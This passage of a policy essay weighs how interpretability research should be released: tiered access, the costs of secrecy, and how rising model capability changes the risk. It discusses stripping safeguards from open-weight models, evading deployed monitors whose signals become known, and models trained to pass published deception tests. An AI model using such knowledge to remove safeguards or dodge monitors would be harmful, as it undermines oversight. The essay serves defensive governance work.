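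Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a release scheme for a single study. Researchers had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that DNA manufacturers' screening systems no longer caught them. They worked confidentially with partners for ten months and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted patches. Their paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), now controls access to the sensitive data and code. Applicants state who they are and what they intend to do, an expert committee reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement with secrecy terms.

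Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The arrangement also provides for a successor organisation and for lifting restrictions when the risk subsides. The H5N1 papers had no such arrangement in 2012. Few interpretability groups could afford an endowment, but several could share one organisation to run such a scheme.

In 2023, interpretability researchers debated whether to publish their work, mostly because it might speed up capabilities research. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, found no general answer and recommended choosing an audience for each result. From smallest to largest, the audiences were a few trusted people given a private document, an online forum popular with safety researchers, the readers of a preprint server, and the readers of a major conference. They thought that basic insights into how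 models work carried the most risk, because they could lead to new designs. Probes and other detection techniques carried less risk, and further examples of a known finding carried very little.

These stages limit who hears about a result, but a result can easily skip a stage. Hobbhahn and Chan mention work by Neel Nanda that spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. They warn that a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the damage, so a record of harmless publications is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

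They also collected other researchers' opinions. Nanda opposed secrecy because he thought interpretability was not yet very good and needed many more people. He thought choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish. Stephen Casper similarly thought it was often better not to do work that was too risky to publish. This is sensible when the danger is obvious from the start, but researchers can't rely on spotting it in time. Nanda himself later misjudged how many people would want the refusal technique.

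Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that making its research private would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded, it would produce serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and he thought researchers would have to start working in private before then. He favoured a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to build stronger models.

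A commenter replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight, which a closed network could pursue without losing much. The commenter thought interpretability was more like building software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. The later history of the refusal technique supports this view, since outsiders wrote the libraries and tutorials that helped it spread. That history also shows that small changes by many people can improve a tool for misuse just as quickly.

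*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting researchers keep dangerous evidence secret but making them claim less. The standards would apply to papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, that claim a powerful model is safe enough or below a danger threshold. If researchers published their evidence, the claim would carry full scientific weight. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel could examine the evidence, and the claim would carry somewhat less weight. If even the panel couldn't see the evidence, researchers could mention their result as background but not use it to justify releasing a model.

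Suppose a company says a probe reliably detects deception in its new model but shows nobody the probe. Under this proposal, it couldn't base a safety claim on the probe in a NeurIPS paper. This drawback to secrecy would discourage the company from restricting more than necessary. The panel would begin by reviewing at most five papers per conference cycle. Its members could not judge work by recent collaborators, which may be difficult to arrange because few people are qualified.

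*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) applies tiers to model weights. It proposes opening models in proportion to the evidence that doing so is safe. Most could remain open. Vetted researchers could download some of the more dangerous ones, and other researchers could experiment in a controlled environment without obtaining the weights. A few models might never be safe to open. A developer would have to show that its own release was safe, whereas under the already-public criterion it would only have to show that something equivalent was available. Requiring proof of safety is reasonable for the weights of a very capable model, but it would burden many harmless interpretability papers.

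| Scheme | What it covers | Most restricted option | Who decides | When restrictions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Results of biological safety tests | Only those who need to act on the information | Not specified | For weaknesses, after a fix or a set period |
| Microsoft and IBBIS | Data and code from one study | Approved researchers who sign an agreement | Expert committee | When the risk subsides |
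| Hobbhahn and Chan | Interpretability results | A few trusted people | The researcher, with advice | Not specified |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Evidence for safety claims | Nobody outside, and a weaker claim | Reviewers and a confidential panel | Not specified |
| Özcan and colleagues | Model weights | Possibly nobody | Developers, following common standards | Possibly when safeguards improve |

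### What restrictions cost

Tiers give power to whoever checks the applicants. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An institutional email address is easy to check, but a newcomer working alone on interpretability may not have one. Reviews can also be slow. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months, and scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal their decisions.

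Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers. They found that researchers had dropped some projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models, and that interpretability was among the areas that needed the most access. If groups also restrict interpretability tools, outsiders would face a second obstacle that a company's own staff do not, giving companies even more of an advantage in judging their own models.

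Restrictions also make results harder to check. According to The Tech (2025), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Science* rejected the first version of the Microsoft study because its description was too vague for others to reproduce. Tiered access solved this by letting approved researchers see the details. But a sceptic whose request the committee turns down still can't see the details needed to check the results.

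The effort of restricting a release may be wasted if somebody else releases the same thing. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. In 2025, Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 while DeepSeek published an open-weight model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the dangers that worried Anthropic, so the example is weak evidence at best.

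The evidence is clearer in biology, where some developers have left virus data out of their models' training. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that third parties can retrain these models on the missing data if it is still online. Some of the researchers behind the five data levels tried this with Evo 2, an open genome model, and the model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses that infect humans.

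The risk that someone publishes a result grows with the number of groups that have it. If ten groups hold equivalent tools and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. The least cautious group then determines whether the result becomes public. Groups such as the members of Soares's network could reduce this risk by consulting each other before publishing. If one publishes anyway, the others should compare what it released with what they are holding back.

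### Four outputs and three tests

The table below applies the already-public test, the uplift test from biosecurity and the coordinated-disclosure test from computer security to four imagined outputs. The verdicts are illustrative, and different facts would change them.

| Output | Is an equivalent already public? | How much would it help a misuser? | Can anyone fix the problem first? | Illustrative verdict |
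|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general method for finding features | Usually something similar | Little, unless it makes safeguards easier to remove | Rarely, since it works on many developers' models | Publish with code, unless it makes misuse much easier |
| Labelled features of a popular open-weight model | The model is, and people can derive the features | Depends on the model, and mostly saves less skilled people time | Not in downloaded copies | Publish most labels, and offer those on dangerous subjects through a hosted service or on request |
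| The signals that a company monitors in a deployed closed model | No, though attackers may discover some by trial and error | A lot, since they need only ordinary access | Yes, the developer can change the monitor | Tell the developer, publish the general lesson after a fix, and keep the list private while it is in use |
| Hazardous knowledge read out of an unreleased model | Perhaps nowhere | Possibly a great deal | The developer can hold the model back, but nobody can patch the knowledge | Tell the developer and the relevant authorities, and publish only the general finding |

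*DUNE* (2026) presents a general method for separating the different concepts to which a single neuron responds. Its ethics statement acknowledges that such work could help people design attacks or manipulate a model's output, but concludes that these risks "are not unique to DUNE" and need no special precautions. This is more informative than answering "N/A" on a checklist, and it may well be right about this technique. But the refusal team could have written the same sentence, and a risk common to a whole field can still grow when one paper makes misuse much easier.

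The tests lead to different conclusions about labelled features. Because people can derive the features from public weights, a loose version of the already-public test would allow a group to release everything. The coordinated-disclosure test gives little reason to wait. Only the uplift test can justify holding anything back, and whether it does depends on what the model can do. Restricting labels would be pointless for a small model from 2024, but it might be worthwhile for a model that can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work.

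All three tests favour restricting what is published about monitoring signals. The decision is harder when an outside researcher reports a blind spot to a developer and the developer does nothing. Announcing after a deadline that the blind spot exists, without giving details, would put pressure on the developer and warn businesses that rely on the model.

When a tool recovers hazardous knowledge from a model that outsiders don't have, the tool could be public and the result secret, because outsiders can't use the tool without the model. Assigning a whole project to one tier therefore makes little sense. A paper could describe the method and report how often it recovered hidden knowledge, but leave out every example of that knowledge.

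### What changes as models become more capable

The same tool can do more harm on a stronger model. Suppose a release adds 440 misusers of a weak model, who each do one unit of harm, for a total of 440 units. A later release adds only 20 misusers, but the model is now strong enough for each to do 50 units, for a total of 1,000. A group that kept the same limit on new misusers would have approved the later release even though it did more harm.

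AI agents also make it easier to recreate what a group has withheld, as Goodfire's agent-written neuron descriptions suggest. As an invented example, suppose outsiders would now need a year to reproduce a restricted tool, and better agents halve this time every year. The same restriction would delay them by six months next year and by about six weeks in three years. Honest researchers would still have to apply for access, so the restriction would become less worthwhile even if applying took no more effort than before.

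A group should not treat everything an agent could derive as already public. Asking an agent to build a tool is less reliable than downloading one because the agent may refuse or make mistakes, and a company that hosts the agent can notice what the user is doing. These obstacles are smaller for people who run open-weight agents on their own machines. A group could test whether a tool is easy to derive by giving a widely available agent the public materials and a fixed budget. If the agent produces a working equivalent in an afternoon, withholding the tool would protect little.

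The already-public criterion has a growing problem, because models may hold results that no public source contains. Until recently, researchers could assume that a language model's dangerous knowledge came mostly from papers and websites, so they could compare its answers with an internet search. This still works for a recipe that the model learned from a textbook, but if a model has worked out a new attack or a new route to a weapon, a search will find nothing to compare it with.

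For biology, Carter and Butchello suggest a higher risk level for tools trained on new experimental data and for tools that produce designs unlike anything in nature. An interpretability group could likewise be more cautious with a tool that recovers a model's own discoveries than with one that recovers information from the model's training data. But the group may not be able to tell which it has found. It would need experts to search the literature, and checking whether a new result is correct could itself be dangerous. Natural language autoencoders also sometimes invent details, so some alarming discoveries will turn out to be false.

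The last change concerns monitoring. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for judging whether models are safe, although they disagreed about how attainable such methods were. As developers rely more on reading a model's internals, it matters more that those readings stay trustworthy. But published descriptions of monitors can end up in later models' training data. Hobbhahn and Chan foresaw this in 2023 and doubted that any filter would keep out all such material. They also worried that organisations would train their models to pass published tests for deception but not others, and suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

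This is a reason to be careful with the details of monitors in use, but not to keep monitoring research secret in general. Outsiders can't judge a developer's claims without knowing what kinds of monitors exist and how well they work. It would be reasonable to publish the principles and error rates, and to restrict the exact settings and some of the test cases.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Several published proposals include ways to adjust restrictions over time. Most come from biosecurity or from the reporting of safety tests, so applying them to interpretability requires inference.

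| Remedy | Closest published proposal | Inferred use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date baseline | Bloomfield and colleagues would govern newly created virus data but not existing data | Compare each tool with what was public on a stated date |
| Capability trigger | Vishwarupe and colleagues would apply their standards to papers about models above a threshold | Reconsider a tool's tier when it works on a model with dangerous abilities |
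| Review date | Vishwarupe and colleagues propose reconsidering their thresholds every year | Review restrictions on a schedule and after major model releases |
| Delay | The Frontier Model Forum suggests wider sharing after a fix or a set period | End restrictions automatically unless someone justifies renewal |
| Limit on cumulative risk | None found for interpretability | Measure how easy all public tools together have made misuse |

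A fixed date prevents each release from being used to justify the next. Bloomfield and colleagues use theirs only to decide which data the rules cover, not to measure added risk. They want to control the most worrying data before it becomes generally available to AI developers, because controlling it afterwards is much harder. An interpretability group could also use a fixed date to measure added risk, by comparing its tool with everything that was public on, say, 1 January 2026.

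Because a fixed baseline goes out of date, groups should also compare the tool with what is public on the day of release. If a tool adds little to what is public that day but much to what was public in January 2026, many small releases have added up. This would be a sign that the field's total contribution to misuse was growing, though it wouldn't settle whether to publish the latest tool.

The NeurIPS proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁶ under a Californian threshold. It would also cover any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues included this second criterion partly because they expect the compute thresholds to become obsolete as training grows more efficient.

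A similar trigger would work well for an autoencoder, which fits one model and its close relatives. If a group trains another autoencoder for a much stronger model, it can choose a new tier for that one. But a general method published today will also work on models that don't exist yet, and no trigger can undo its publication. Before publishing a method, a group therefore has to judge the risk for the models it expects over the next few years. It could still apply the trigger to later improvements and to instructions for using the method on new models.

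Similarly, a review can loosen a restriction but can't restore one after people have downloaded the files, so a group that is unsure about a potentially severe danger should start with a stricter tier and relax it later. Many proposals recommend regular reviews without saying how often. Yearly reviews suit a conference, but they may be too infrequent for interpretability tools when developers release several models a year. A group could also review its restrictions whenever a much stronger model comes out in the same family.

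How long a delay should last depends on its purpose. If a developer can fix the problem, the delay should last about as long as the repair. If others could soon derive the output, withholding it for much longer than they would need would hamper honest researchers and protect nobody. If neither applies, the group should wait for a particular event, such as the widespread adoption of a defence, as Microsoft did. A fixed period such as 12 months could make things worse, because the models available when it ends will be more capable.

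An emergency may also be a reason to share sooner. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because researchers need to exchange it quickly. Likewise, if criminals are already exploiting a weakness in a popular model, more defenders may need the restricted details, though that doesn't require making them public.

Limiting cumulative risk is the least developed of these remedies. Groups could measure this risk with a shared test rather than by adding up their own estimates, since each would probably underestimate its contribution and none would account for how its tool combines with the others. Twice a year, people with modest technical skills would try to remove the safeguards from the best open-weight model, using anything publicly available. The organisers would record how long it took, what it cost and how well the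 altered model worked. If the time fell from two weeks to two days, groups would have good reason to restrict new tools that could reduce it further.

The test would also include retraining and other methods unrelated to interpretability. If those already let a beginner remove the safeguards in an hour, restricting interpretability tools to prevent this would achieve very little. The organisers could publish the times and costs without saying which combination of tools worked best.
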